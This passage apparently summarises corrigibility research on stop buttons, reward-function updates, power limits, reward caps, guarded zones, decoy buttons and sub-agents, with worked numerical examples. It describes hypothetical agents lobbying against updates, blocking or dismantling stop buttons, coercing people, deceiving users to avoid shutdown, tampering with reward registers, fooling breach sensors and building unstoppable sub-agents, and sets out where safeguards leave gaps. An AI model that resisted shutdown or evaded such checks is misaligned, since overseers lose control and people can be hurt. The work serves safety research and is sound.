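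Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. Since a petrol car is worth 2, this raised the bribe needed by 5,000 cars, and the agent refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. A still larger penalty would make bribery harder, but the agent might then devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites, and an attacker could extort cars from it with a threat that is unlikely to be real.

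### The cost of planning for a fixed goal

Under S1, the agent always plans as if its current goal were permanent, like the subsidy agency described earlier. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness, and it leads the agent to waste resources and neglect things it will need for its next goal.

In one simulation from the 2020 paper, the agent can give up one step of production to build machinery that raises its output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. With γ = 0.9, the extra cars make up for the lost ones after two more steps. The protected agent made this investment whenever the opportunity came before the update, even in the sixth step, when it gave up ten cars to build machinery it never used. The unprotected agents invested only if they could at least break even before the update.

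In another simulation, the machinery for electric cars breaks down at the tenth step unless the agent maintains it at the third. The unprotected agent did the maintenance because it expected to need the machinery after the update. The protected agent was planning to build petrol cars forever, so it skipped the maintenance. It switched to electric cars when people told it to, but it could do nothing useful after the machinery broke down.

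An agent like this may also destroy equipment. Suppose it can scrap its electric car machinery and use the metal to build one extra petrol car. In its planning world, it gains 2 and loses nothing by doing this, so it scraps the machinery. An update the next day can change the agent's goal but can't restore the machinery.

Holtman's remedy is to add a penalty to the petrol car function:

*R*_PM = *R*_P − 10,000 if V*_E < 5, and *R*_P otherwise.

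*R*_P is the ordinary reward for petrol cars, and V*_E is the reward an agent rewarded for electric cars could expect from the current state. If the agent lets its ability to make electric cars fall too low, the penalty applies. In the simulation, the penalty was enough to make the agent do the maintenance. The penalty doesn't depend on when the update comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. Holtman considered this upkeep important enough to propose a sixth requirement, that an agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for a minimally successful shutdown.

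This penalty preserves only the ability to make electric cars. If people later want the factory to make paperclips, it may no longer have suitable equipment. Holtman therefore suggests calculating penalties for a large and varied set of possible future goals. The method resembles attainable utility preservation, but Holtman wants to keep the agent's own equipment flexible, while Turner and his co-authors wanted to prevent irreversible damage to the agent's surroundings. People can adjust the penalties through the terminal, but they have to include them in each new reward function because an upload replaces the old function completely.

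Another option is to let what would happen after the button press slightly affect the agent's earlier decisions. Holtman tried this by giving the agent only 90% of the full compensation. The agent became more careful about what it built, but it also gained a weak incentive to lobby. With this method, designers can't give the agent more foresight without accepting some interference.

Everitt and colleagues describe agents that plan for changes to their reward function without trying to influence those changes. One kind maximises the reward function that people would have uploaded if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. On the grid with the rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that the user would have uploaded a reward function for diamonds under this policy, so it collects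 diamonds. It has no reason to manipulate the real correction, because its goal depends on what would have happened under the safe policy.

Such an agent can prepare for several possible goals at once, which may make it more careful about side effects. However, it needs an accurate model of how people decide on corrections, and it can require a lot of computation. It may also have an incentive to learn more about what people would have chosen, and could try to do so by harmful means. The ITC agent needs no such model because it uses whatever function the terminal sends.

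## Incentives that arise through the people the agent models

Neither the SI agent nor the ITC agent expects to lose anything when people use its controls. But the planning world also contains people who care about those controls. They feel safer when they can reach a stop button, and they act differently if they find that it doesn't work. If their reactions affect the agent's reward, the agent has an indirect incentive to influence what happens to the button.

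Holtman distinguishes the people in the learning world, who are real if the agent is deployed, from those in the planning world, who are models made by the learning system. A good model of real people will treat a stop button as real people do, so the modelled people rely on the button even though pressing it doesn't stop the agent in the planning world.

### Why blocking the button can help a threat

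Holtman's paperclip maker, described earlier, considers threatening to kill people unless they help it. Its reward function counts paperclips and doesn't mention the button, but its planning can still lead it there:

1. The agent predicts that a threat might get it many helpers, who would make many more paperclips.
2. It predicts that people who can reach the button will probably refuse to help and press it, because they expect a press to end the threat.
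3. It predicts that more of them will give in if they can't reach the button, so the threat is worth more if the agent blocks the button first.
4. It estimates its chance of getting to the button before the overseers press it.
5. It compares the whole plan with honest work and takes the first step of whichever is worth more.

In an invented example, honest work is worth 100, successful coercion 500 and failed coercion 80. If coercion succeeds with probability *q*, its expected value is 80 + 420*q*. In this example, *q* is 2% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it tries to block the button first.

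| Plan | Chance of success | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | – | 100 |
| Threaten people and leave the button alone | 2% | 88.4 |
| Block the button, then threaten people | 10% | 122 |

The agent heads for the button. Blocking the button adds 33.6 to the value of the threat, but an agent that meant to work honestly would waste effort by blocking it.

The agent loses little if coercion fails, partly because of the counterfactual design. If the overseers press the button first in the planning world, the button does nothing and the agent goes back to making paperclips. A factual planner would expect the button to stop it. If that reduced the value of failure to 0, coercion would be worth 500*q*, and the factual planner would try it only if the chance of success, *q*, were above 20%. So the edit that removes the direct incentive to block the button also stops the button from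 deterring the agent.

The button still works in the learning world, and Holtman wants people and automated systems to watch for an agent that moves to block it, so that they can press it first. If the agent predicts that they will win every race, it has no reason to start one. Suppose the 10% in the table combines a 12.5% chance that the agent wins the race with an 80% chance that people then give in. If the overseers could cut the agent's chance of winning to 5%, the overall chance would fall to 4%, coercion would be worth 96.8, and the agent would work honestly. But the agent acts on its own estimate of its chances, so it may start a race that it is almost certain to lose.

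### The gap between the two protections

The agent has a reason to coerce people only when 80 + 420*q* is above 100, which means a chance of success above 4.8%. If U_max is 150, the power limit trips when 80 + 420*q* is above 150, which means a chance above 16.7%. The agent is then stopped before it takes the first step, which Holtman calls the lucky case. Between these two thresholds, coercion is the agent's best plan and neither protection keeps it from starting. The agent in the table, with a 10% chance and a U_p of 122, is in this range.

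If the agent's chance of success grows slowly, the agent will start when the chance passes 4.8%, long before the limit would trip. The limit can prevent the first step only if the chance jumps from below 4.8% to a level that trips the limit, for example because the agent discovers a much better plan.

The limit may still trip later, because the program recalculates U_p at every step. Once the agent has blocked the button, its chance of success is 80%, so U_p rises to 416 and the program stops the agent. By then the agent may have injured people on its way to the button. The risk of being stopped doesn't deter the agent, because the planning world also leaves out the power limit.

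Designers can change the size of the gap and the point where it begins:

| Change to the example | Coercion pays above | Power limit trips above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Lower U_max to 120 | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Make failure worth 0 | 20% | 30% |
| Cap the value of success at 200 | 16.7% | 58.3% |

The width of the gap is (U_max − 100) / (value of success − value of failure). Lowering U_max narrows the gap, but if U_max is 120, the interlock also stops an agent that finds an honest way to raise its output by 25%.

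Making failure worse for the agent narrows the gap a little and, more usefully, makes the agent need a much better chance of success before it tries. A penalty for threats in *R* could do this, though it would have the usual loopholes. The owners could also announce that they will cut off the wire supply of any agent that threatens them. A promise to press the stop button wouldn't work, because the agent loses nothing in the planning world when the button is pressed.

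Holtman proposes capping the reward to make it less attractive for an agent to tamper with its sensors. The cap also makes coercion less attractive, but it holds down U_p, so the power limit trips later. If the cap reduced the value of success to 140, coercion would be worthwhile for the agent above 33.3%, and the power limit would never trip, even after the agent had won. Designers who use both the cap and the power limit should therefore set them together.

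### Deception and dependence

An agent can also keep people from pressing the stop button by misleading them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Suppose the chatbot is an SI agent and has given a user bad advice. If the user finds out, they will press the button and also lose interest in the conversation. The chatbot is indifferent to the press, but the loss of interest would reduce its reward. It therefore has an incentive to hide the bad advice, and hiding it would also keep the user from pressing the button.

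Carey and Everitt define a property they call vigilance, which a deceived user may lack. A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever

E[*U* | what they know] < E[*U* if the agent shuts down | what they know],

where *U* is the person's own utility. To count as "shutdown instructable", an agent must ensure that the person is vigilant, and it must also meet two other conditions. It must shut down whenever the person asks, together with any sub-agents. It must also be cautious, which means that shutting it down never leaves people worse off, on average, than some neutral level. Without this last condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A hospital whose only pharmacy depends on an AI agent may hesitate to switch it off even when it is doing harm.

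Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties is beneficial, meaning that people's expected utility is at or above the neutral level. The SI agent's program provides only part of the first property, because it makes the agent stop when the signal reaches the compute core but doesn't stop its sub-agents. Nothing in the design ensures that people know enough to ask for a stop, or that stopping won't harm them. They find the same weakness in indifference methods generally, which remove the agent's incentive to control the instruction but give it no incentive to make sure the instruction is correct.

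Even their stronger standard permits some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person could still let it continue, because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

### When people find that the controls do nothing

In the coercion case, the agent tries to influence people. It can also have an incentive to block the button because, in the planning world, it keeps acting after people press the button, and they react to this.

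The earlier calculation for the SI agent, with a reward of 10 per step and γ = 0.9, assumed that people press the button and then leave the machine alone. Suppose they notice it is still running and disconnect its motors two steps later. The planned agent now earns 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29, or about 34.4, instead of 100. It would earn 90 if it could use the first step to block the button without anyone noticing, and people then left its motors alone, so it blocks the button. In the learning world, the press would have stopped the machine and nobody would have touched its motors.

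Better learning doesn't remove this incentive. The prediction function has to cover what would happen if the machine kept working after a press, and it may correctly predict that people would then disconnect the motors.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* simulates this effect in the same car factory as before, but this time the people can also attack the factory. If the agent keeps building petrol cars after the update, and using the terminal again has no effect, the people conclude that something is broken. After three steps of unwanted petrol car production, they destroy the equipment that only petrol cars need. The agent can also lobby to delay the attack.

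The protected agent never lobbied in the first simulation. In the second, it sometimes did:

| Lobbying power (steps of delay per round) | Does the real agent lobby before the update? | Does the agent lobby after the update in its imagined future? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2 and 5 | No | Yes |

The imagined future comes from the balancing term, which compensates the agent for what it loses from an update. To calculate this compensation, the program simulates an agent that ignores the terminal and keeps building petrol cars, so the people in the simulation attack. Afterwards the factory can build only electric cars, which earn 10 per step under the petrol function instead of 20. The attack reduces the compensation, and an earlier update makes the simulated attack happen sooner. The real agent can therefore increase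 its expected total by delaying the update.

This happens only at middling power because of how long the imagined agent can delay the attack by lobbying after the update. If each round of lobbying delays the attack by *L* steps, and the agent lobbies in every step, the usual wait of three steps grows to at most about 3/(1 − *L*), which is 6 steps when *L* is 0.5 and 15 when it is 0.8. The factory runs for 25 steps, and 19 remain after an update at the usual time. Lobbying after the update can't delay the attack for all 19 at either value of *L*, so the agent also gains by delaying the update.

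When *L* is 1 or more, each round of lobbying delays the attack by at least one step. The imagined agent can then hold off the attack until about the end of the factory's life, so the real agent gains nothing by lobbying before the update. When *L* is 0.2 or 0.3, lobbying before the update probably isn't worthwhile, because the agent loses a petrol car now in return for a small delay to an attack that is still many steps away.

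The real people never attack, because the real agent switches to electric cars as soon as they update its reward function. But at moderate levels of power, the lobbying delays that update.

The unwanted lobbying disappears as the agent becomes more powerful, which the paper describes as encouraging. This is only modestly reassuring, because an agent whose power grows gradually may pass through the middle range on the way. The result also depends on the agent being able to talk the imagined people out of attacking. If they attacked at once and lobbying could not stop them, even a powerful agent might want to delay the update.

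The ITC agent has the same problem, since it behaves exactly like the agent with the balancing term. The people in its planning world have an input terminal that never works, and they may respond by attacking the agent.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a more recent design that also scores actions as though the agent had refused any update, then adds a small bonus for accepting. In Hudson's example, an agent walks to a target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It could first make a detour to a button that disables such requests, but it has no reason to if it can refuse them without losing reward. This reasoning fails if refusing lowers the agent's expected reward. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 100 and the detour reduces this to 90. If there is a 50% chance of a request, and people who see the agent refuse one always dismantle it before it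 reaches the target, the direct route is worth only 50, so the agent would take the detour and disable the requests.

### Editing people's strength and defences

Designers could try to remove these incentives by changing the people in the planning world. Holtman considers this for an agent with a white-box planning world, one whose contents engineers can read. The planning world's starting state might be a long list of physical objects with their positions and movements, and a program could add or delete objects before the agent starts to plan. If the learned model is a black box, there is no such list to edit.

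One option is to give the people in the agent's model weapons, allies or abilities that real people don't have. The agent then expects to do worse in a fight and is less willing to start one. In the coercion example, if an edit reduced the chance of success from 10% to 2%, the value of blocking the button and threatening people would fall from 122 to 88.4, so the agent would work honestly.

Holtman warns that the same edit may make a real ITC agent more dangerous. The car factory example suggests that the edit could make the agent less willing to attack people but give it a stronger reason to keep them away from the terminal. The modelled people there attack because their terminal doesn't work, and stronger people can do more damage. If they could destroy the whole factory instead of only the petrol car equipment, each step of delay would save the agent 20 in reward instead of 10. A round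 of lobbying lowers its reward by 2, so if we ignore discounting, lobbying would be worthwhile at a power above 0.1 instead of 0.2.

Adding imaginary defences to the planning world may be safer than adding imaginary weapons. A strong barrier around the stop button would lower the agent's chance of blocking the button, and people couldn't use the barrier to attack the factory. The agent would still have a reason to talk people out of using the button.

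The other option is to delete some of the weapons people really have from the planning world, so that the agent doesn't plan for them. This makes people more likely to win a real fight. It is also easier to combine with the ITC design, probably because it leaves the modelled people weaker and their imagined attacks less damaging.

But a hidden weapon can't deter the agent. Suppose armed guards reduce its real chance of successful coercion from 10% to 3%. If the guards appear in the planning world, coercion is worth 92.6 and the agent leaves people alone. If designers delete the guards from the planning world, the agent still expects 122 from coercion and starts a fight that it will lose 97% of the time. People may get hurt in that fight even when the guards win.

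Holtman points out that the emergency stop on an ITC agent's terminal already works like an invisible weapon, and it needs no white-box editing.

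## Damage to the interlocks and sub-agents that escape them

An agent can destroy its stop button even if it has no reason to keep people from pressing it. It might have a use for the metal in the button, or it might wreck the interlock's electronics while trying to reach the adjacent memory that holds its reward. A learning agent can also hit the button by accident, because it occasionally takes random actions. In his 2021 paper, Holtman accepts that no technique will provably reduce such risks to zero. He therefore recommends giving any potentially powerful agent several safety mechanisms, so that they are unlikely to all fail at once.

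Research on shutdown doesn't always cover this kind of damage. Soares and colleagues originally wanted agents that tend to repair broken safety measures, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets aside repair and preservation to focus on agents that try to prevent shutdown requests.

### The terminal as scrap metal

The ITC agent is indifferent to the signal from its input terminal but not to the terminal itself. A paperclip maker could turn the steel in the terminal's case into paperclips, so the terminal still gives it a path to value. Engineers can't remove this path as they removed the signal's, because the steel is represented by a small part of a learned model and can earn reward in the same way as any other steel.

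Suppose the agent makes 10 paperclips per step and could instead spend one step taking the terminal apart to get enough steel for 30 extra clips. It would gain a net 20 clips, and in the planning world it would lose nothing when the terminal stopped working. The SI agent's stop button is vulnerable in the same way, because the agent might use the button's wires to repair a motor.

Holtman's remedy is for the owners to put the terminal far from the factory and keep a steady supply of scrap metal and spare parts nearby, so that the terminal is a poor source of materials. If the round trip takes five steps, the agent gives up 50 clips to gain 30, so it keeps working. This is cheap and needs no change to the reward function. But if a delivery fails and the factory runs out of steel, the agent gives up nothing by making the trip and still gains 30 clips. Distance also works less well for an emergency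 stop button, which has to be within reach of the people near the machine.

The designers can't write the supply depot into the planning world by hand, because the learning system fills in that part. They have to build a real depot and rely on the agent to learn about it. Holtman suggests making the purpose of such measures easy to recognise, which lowers the risk that the agent's model leaves them out.

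### An agent that can reach its own reward

In Holtman's example, a sensor on the production line counts the new paperclips and sends the number to the compute core at every step. The number arrives in the input registers, a few memory cells that the reward function reads. The agent therefore maximises the number in the registers, which is not always the number of paperclips. If its learned model is accurate enough to include the sensor and the core, it can consider three kinds of plan:

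1. It can make more paperclips.
2. It can alter the sensor so that it sends higher numbers.
3. It can alter the core so that higher numbers appear in the registers directly.

Altering the core is the most dangerous plan, because the interlock software runs there too. The agent also has little reason to be careful with the rest of the core. In the planning world, the policy that the program is testing chooses the agent's actions, not the modelled processor, so the plan continues even if that processor is destroyed. A robot arm might push circuits aside to reach the registers, and the real core would then crash or keep running without its interlocks.

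*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* notes that some agents may never develop this incentive, because their learning system happens to predict that no physical attack can change the core. If an agent does develop it, the incentive can be as strong as the ITF agent's reason to seize its terminal, since the registers may hold an equally huge number.

### Capping the reward

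Holtman's first defence is to limit how much the agent can gain. The reward function becomes

*R* = min(*M*, count),

where *M* is a generous estimate of what the agent could ever produce in one step by honest means. He uses *M* = 5,000 as an example. With γ = 0.99, the most that tampering can earn is

*B* = 5,000 + 0.99 × 5,000 + 0.99² × 5,000 + … = 500,000.

Suppose the factory normally makes 2,500 clips per step, so that honest work is worth 250,000, and the cap is twice the expected output, as in the 2020 paper. Tampering can then at most double the agent's total. If it loses the agent 69 steps of production, it isn't worth doing even when it is certain to succeed, because discounting reduces the 500,000 to just under 250,000.

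Quick tampering is still worthwhile for the agent if an attempt takes one step, the agent can go back to work after a failure, and the chance of success is at least slightly over 1%. The owners could remove the gain from tampering completely by lowering *M* to 2,500, but the agent would then have no reason to improve its production. They also have to raise *M* as the factory improves, which Holtman suggests doing through an ITC-style input terminal.

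### Guarded zones

The next defence makes tampering risky. Engineers set up two guarded zones, one around the counting sensor and one around the compute core, with sensors of the kind found in burglar alarms. If anything enters either zone, the breach signal changes from 0 to 1, and the agent pays a penalty:

*R* = min(*M*, count) − β*B* × breach.

When β is above 1, a single step of detected breach costs more than tampering could ever earn. Holtman also considers an agent that has found a way in with a 99% chance of going unnoticed. With β = 200, the penalty is 100 million, and the expected gain is

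0.99*B* − 0.01 × 200*B* = 0.99*B* − 2*B* = −1.01*B*,

or a loss of 505,000. The agent keeps out.

The 2020 paper describes a physical layout for a car factory. The compute core has its own building, some distance from the factory, with 5 metres of mostly empty space around it. The breach sensors are on the surface of the core, inside the zone they protect, so the agent can't disable them without entering that zone. Long cables, mostly underground, connect the core to the factory, and the input terminal is even further away. A breach also sets off an alarm for human guards, who can respond even if the penalty fails to deter the agent.

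An agent could dig up a cable outside both zones and feed false counts into it. Holtman proposes encrypting the data and having the sensors send regular messages, so that the core can detect a forged or missing one. An agent could also stage a fake scene in front of the counting sensor without entering the zone, which is harder to prevent. Holtman relies on people to notice this trick and upload a better reward function.

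The penalty also fails if the agent can fool the breach sensors well enough. At a 99.8% chance of going unnoticed, tampering is worth 0.998*B* − 0.4*B*, or 299,000, which is more than the 250,000 from honest work. The designers could raise β, but the agent loses reward whenever anything enters a zone, including a stranger or an animal. If the chance of this is one in a million per step, the expected loss per step is 100 clips with β = 200 and 10,000 with β = 20,000. The larger loss is twice what the agent can earn in a step, so the agent would put most of its effort into keeping intruders away. Holtman warns that the resulting defences could be dangerous to innocent people.

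The penalty can also interfere with the stop button. If engineers usually press the button and then walk up to the core to service it, the agent can learn to expect a breach after each press. In the planning world it would incur the penalty for that breach, so it would have a reason to prevent the press. The owners can avoid this by switching off the breach sensors before anyone goes in, so that the agent's record never links servicing to a penalty.

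### A decoy button

Holtman proposes adding a decoy, which he calls a honeypot, instead of raising β again. The honeypot is a button in its own guarded zone that gives the agent a large reward *H*. Pressing it in the real world triggers another interlock, which stops the agent. The planning world leaves out this interlock like the others, so the agent has no direct incentive to disable it before pressing the button.

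The amounts have to be in the right order:

*B* < *H* < penalty for entering the decoy zone < penalty for entering the other zones.

*H* is above *B* so that the decoy is worth more than any tampering. The decoy's penalty is above *H* because otherwise an agent that can't fool the sensors would walk in and press the button. The other penalties are higher still, so that an agent with a way of fooling the sensors that sometimes fails will prefer to use it on the decoy.

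In the paperclip example, *H* could be 600,000, with penalties of 50 million for the decoy zone and 100 million for the others. If the agent's trick works equally well everywhere, its options look like this:

| Chance that the sensors notice | Value of tampering with the core | Extra value of pressing the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 399,500 | 550,000 |
| 1% | −505,000 | 100,000 |
| 5% | −4,525,000 | −1,900,000 |

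The agent can press the decoy and still make paperclips, so the last column is in addition to its 250,000 from honest work. At 0.1%, an agent without a decoy would attack the core. At 1%, the agent's trick isn't yet good enough to attack the core, but the agent goes to the decoy and the interlock stops the agent. The owners then know that something can fool their sensors and can fix the problem before they restart the agent.

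The program could give an earlier warning by checking the agent's plan. Holtman suggests adding up the predicted probabilities of a breach signal or a decoy press at each step from 50 to 500 steps ahead, and alerting people when the total gets too high. An undetected breach doesn't produce a breach signal, but a plan that includes such a breach should also include a decoy press.

This assumes the agent has limited resources and has to choose where to go first. An agent with enough robots might send them to the decoy and the core at the same time. The decoy also doesn't help if the trick works only on the sensors around the core.

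### Random actions

These rewards and penalties don't affect random actions, because the program picks those without comparing plans. An agent that takes one step per second and acts at random 1% of the time takes 864 random actions a day. If one in a million of them would damage an interlock, one agent will cause such damage about once every three years, and a fleet of a thousand agents will cause it almost every day.

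Holtman switches off fully random actions during a breach. Suppose a random action takes a robot one metre into the 5-metre zone around the core. Its next action comes from the plan, and the penalty gives it a reason to leave. But a robot that can cover 6 metres in one step could reach the core in a single random action, so the zone must be wider than the maximum distance the robot can move before the sensors respond.

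Designers can also have the agent do most of its exploring in a simulator, and make its random actions rarer as it learns. But an agent that never explores near its interlocks has less evidence about what happens there, and the penalties deter it only if it predicts them well. The 2020 paper describes safe exploration in the real world as a largely open problem.

### How the cap weakens the power limit

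The SI agent's power limit already gives some protection against tampering. Without a cap, a 1% chance of putting 10^10000 in the registers raises U_p to around 10^9998, far above any U_max, so the interlock stops the agent as soon as the agent finds a plausible way to tamper, before it takes the first step.

With the cap, U_p can never exceed *B*, which is 500,000 in the paperclip factory. U_max therefore has to be below 500,000, or the interlock would never trip, even while the agent was tampering with its registers. Suppose the designers set it at 375,000, which is 1.5 times the value of honest work. If tampering takes one step, the interlock trips only when the chance of success is above about 52%. But tampering that quick is worthwhile to the agent at just over 1%, so the power limit doesn't stop the agent from starting to tamper when the chance is between these two figures, a gap similar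 to the one for coercion.

The cap therefore makes tampering less attractive but also harder to notice. The guarded zones partly compensate, since they deter the agent even when U_p is low. The decoy also restores some of the warning, because its reward isn't capped. An agent with a 0.1% chance of being noticed expects 550,000 from the decoy on top of 250,000 from honest work, so its U_p rises to about 800,000 and trips the limit.

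### Sub-agents

Even if the agent can't alter its own core, it may be able to build a second agent with a better one. Holtman points out that protecting the core therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

The power limit does account for sub-agents, because U_p includes all the reward the agent expects, whoever does the work. The agent that earns 10 per step, with γ = 0.9 and a U_max of 150, could spend three steps building a sub-agent, earning nothing during that time, and then earn a total of 20 per step with its help. At the start, U_p is 145.8, so the agent begins the work. One step later, U_p is 162, and the interlock stops the agent before it finishes the sub-agent.

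The outcome is worse if the sub-agent becomes powerful only after it starts running. Suppose the agent expects a total output of 14 per step. U_p is then about 102 at the start and 140 when the sub-agent is ready, so the interlock doesn't trip. If the sub-agent later finds an unexpected way to raise the total to 20, U_p jumps to 200 and the interlock stops the main agent, but the sub-agent keeps running.

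Holtman thinks the sub-agent is unlikely to have interlocks of its own, because they wouldn't help the main agent earn reward. The planning world even gives the main agent a reason to leave them out. The main agent's own interlocks have no effect in that world, but a sub-agent's stop button still works there. Suppose a sub-agent earns 10 per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and the main agent expects people to press the sub-agent's button after two steps. The sub-agent is then worth 19 with a button and 100 without one. This is the original stop button problem, and the edit that solved it for the main agent's button doesn't cover the sub-agent's.

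Making sub-agents obey the main agent isn't enough either, because the Null action sends them no command to stop. The designers would need a shutdown policy in which the main agent orders every sub-agent to stop before taking the Null action.

### Which sub-agents an agent prefers to build

Holtman examined a related question in his 2020 car factory, using the agents with a compensating reward. At the third step, the agent can build a second petrol car line run by a sub-agent. It can choose a line that stops on command or one that never stops, and both cost the same.

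| Agent | Line it builds | Does it lobby against the button press? |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full compensation | Either, as it is indifferent | No |
| Full compensation, plus a penalty for losing the ability to do well after the press | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of full compensation | Stoppable | Yes |

The uncompensated agent chooses the stoppable line because it expects to lose 2 for every petrol car built after the press. Full compensation removes this reason to choose the stoppable line, along with the reason to lobby. The added penalty gives the agent a reason to choose the stoppable line again, because a line that keeps building ten unwanted cars per step would ruin its score after the press. Even the stoppable line builds ten more cars before the signal reaches it.

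The penalty fails if the sub-agent makes only petrol engines. The reward function counts only finished cars, so the agent isn't penalized if an unstoppable engine line keeps running after the press. None of the agents in the table has a reason to make the line stoppable.

Holtman considers several ways to close this gap. He expects an agent unsure of its future tasks to prefer stoppable sub-agents, and penalties for losing flexibility would strengthen that preference. However, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* mentions that building an unstoppable sub-agent can be a winning move in some competitive situations. Society could also ensure that components with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest, which would help as long as the agent buys its parts on the open market.

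A direct penalty for unstoppable sub-agents needs definitions of "sub-agent" and "stopped" that leave few loopholes. Holtman imagines a hobby club, subsidised by the agent, where people enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. After a button press the agent would probably stop paying, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club, or prevent the members from starting another with their own money. He suggests basing the definition on property rights, so that stopping means bringing everything the agent owns close to a standstill.

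### Proposals since 2021

Holtman still called the problem of stopping sub-agents unsolved in 2021. Two proposals from 2025 address it directly.

Hudson extends the corrigibility transformation to everything the agent builds, including agents built by its sub-agents. The new score for an action is

*Q*(*s*, *a*₀) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) otherwise.

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) is the long-term value of taking the action in state *s* while refusing all updates to the agent and its descendants, and δ is the bonus for accepting. The underlying reward function also penalises the creation of any agent that lacks the same property. In the earlier example, the sub-agent with a stop button is now worth 100 instead of 19, because the calculation assumes that the main agent can refuse the shutdown on its behalf. The version without one is also worth 100, so even a small penalty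 makes the agent build the stoppable one.

Hudson claims that this does not reduce performance when nobody requests an update. But the penalty still depends on recognising which actions create an uncorrectable agent, which Holtman found hard to define. An obvious copy of the agent is easy to penalise, but it is much less clear whether the penalty applies when the agent contracts with an outside company that then builds an agent of its own.

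*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of values for an agent and claims that it meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, even for agents that create copies of themselves. The paper proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of a version of the off-switch game. For agents that spawn others over many steps, it shows only that the probability of breaking any of the safety requirements stays below a limit if the agent has learned each of its values to within a mean-squared error of ε and its plans fall short of the best by at most ε.

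The limit helps only if ε is small, and engineers would have to estimate that error for an agent that builds machines nobody has tested. The limit also applies only to agents that have these values to begin with. If the main agent builds a different kind of sub-agent because its predictions are wrong, people need a separate way to stop the sub-agent, such as control over its power supply.

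## What happens when the learned model is wrong

The calculations for the SI agent have mostly assumed that its learned prediction function, *L*, is accurate. If *L* is wrong about what happens when somebody presses the stop button, the agent can again have a reason to guard the button.

### How good the model has to be

Holtman defines two standards for a learning system ℒ. It is a perfect learner if there is some step after which

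P(ℒ(*O*ₜ) = *S*) = 1,

where *O*ₜ is the observational record at step *t*. From then on, *L* is exactly the true rule *S*. A reasonable learner meets the same condition with ≈ in place of the equals sign.

The proof that the SI agent has no direct incentive to protect its button assumes perfect learning. With reasonable learning, much depends on the test that designers use to decide whether *L* is close enough. Suppose a benchmark contains 10,000 situations and someone presses the button in five of them. A model can score 99.95% and still be wrong every time someone presses the button.

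Both standards also allow a period of bad predictions at the start. Holtman therefore wants the agent to begin work with a model already close to *S* and a learning system unlikely to make large mistakes later. Designers can also switch learning off when they deploy the agent, as they do with many existing systems. Engineers then have one fixed model to test, and new data can neither add mistakes to it nor correct existing ones.

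A real agent can't compare *L* with *S* directly, because it sees the world only through its sensors. For this case Holtman compares sensor readings. Let *sr* give the readings that the real surroundings produce, and *srp* the readings that the model predicts from its own internal state. For every state and every action, the readings must match at the start and one step later:

*sr*(*S*₀, real) ≈ *srp*(*S*₀, model) and *sr*(*S*₁, real) ≈ *srp*(*S*₁, model).

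The model can otherwise represent the world in any form, including one that no person can interpret. This makes the test practical, but it misses anything that no sensor reads, such as a person behind a wall. It also checks only one step ahead, while an agent may plan thousands of steps ahead, and errors small enough to pass the test can add up over that many steps.

Nobody can check every case, because even a machine with 100 on/off sensors and ten possible actions has more than 10³¹ combinations of sensor readings and action. Holtman suggests that a proof about the learning system itself, for example that it follows a particular law of reasoning from evidence, could add some confidence about untested combinations.

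### A model in which the button blows up the factory

Holtman gives an example of a mistake that restores the direct incentive. Suppose *L* wrongly predicts that a press will set off explosives and destroy the agent's paperclip factory. The agent will plan as if the explosives were real, even though there are none.

The agent that earns 10 per step, with γ = 0.9, again expects a press after two steps. If *L* is certain of the explosion, leaving the button alone is worth 19 and blocking it is worth 90, as for an agent without any protection. If *L* gives the explosion a probability *e*, leaving the button alone is worth 100 − 81*e*, so blocking is better when *e* is above 10/81. A more patient agent, or one that can block the button more cheaply, needs a smaller mistake:

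| Discount factor | Reward lost by blocking | Blocking pays if *L* puts the explosion above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.1% |

A small learning mistake can make the agent start to care about its button, as long as *L* wrongly connects the press to a loss of reward. Holtman argues that the mistake must be large as well as specific, but an agent with γ = 0.99 that can block the button with little loss of reward needs to give this false connection a probability of only one in a thousand. Patience, which was harmless with an accurate model, therefore becomes a risk again.

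A correct prediction can do the same damage if engineers wire the button carelessly. In Holtman's diagrams, the motors belong to the agent's surroundings. If a press directly cuts their power, this behavior is part of *S*, and a perfect learner will include it in the planning world. The agent then expects to lose reward after a press, so it again has a reason to prevent one. A power cut at the end of a stop therefore has to be triggered by a command that the compute core sends only in stop mode, because the agent in the planning world never enters that mode. The same applies to a backup timer that cuts the power if a shutdown policy takes too long.

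Holtman's 2020 version of the ITC agent has some extra protection, because its model is built so that predictions about the rest of the world can't use the signal from the input terminal. The model therefore can't predict that a new signal will blow up the factory. It can still wrongly predict that a finger on the terminal's keyboard will, since fingers and keyboards are part of the rest of the world.

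### A model that ignores what the agent does

Suppose the packing machine has always run fast in the morning and slow in the afternoon. A model that predicts output from the time of day alone fits the machine's record perfectly, and so does one that predicts output from the speed the machine chooses. Their predictions differ only in cases that have never happened, such as a slow morning.

Holtman describes two models that score very well on past data without using the agent's chosen action. One is a giant lookup table that lists, for every recorded state, the state that came next. The other contains a simulation of the agent's compute core, which the learning system may have built from observations of the core or from design documents on the internet. In that model, the simulated core drives the motors, so the action the planner is testing has no effect.

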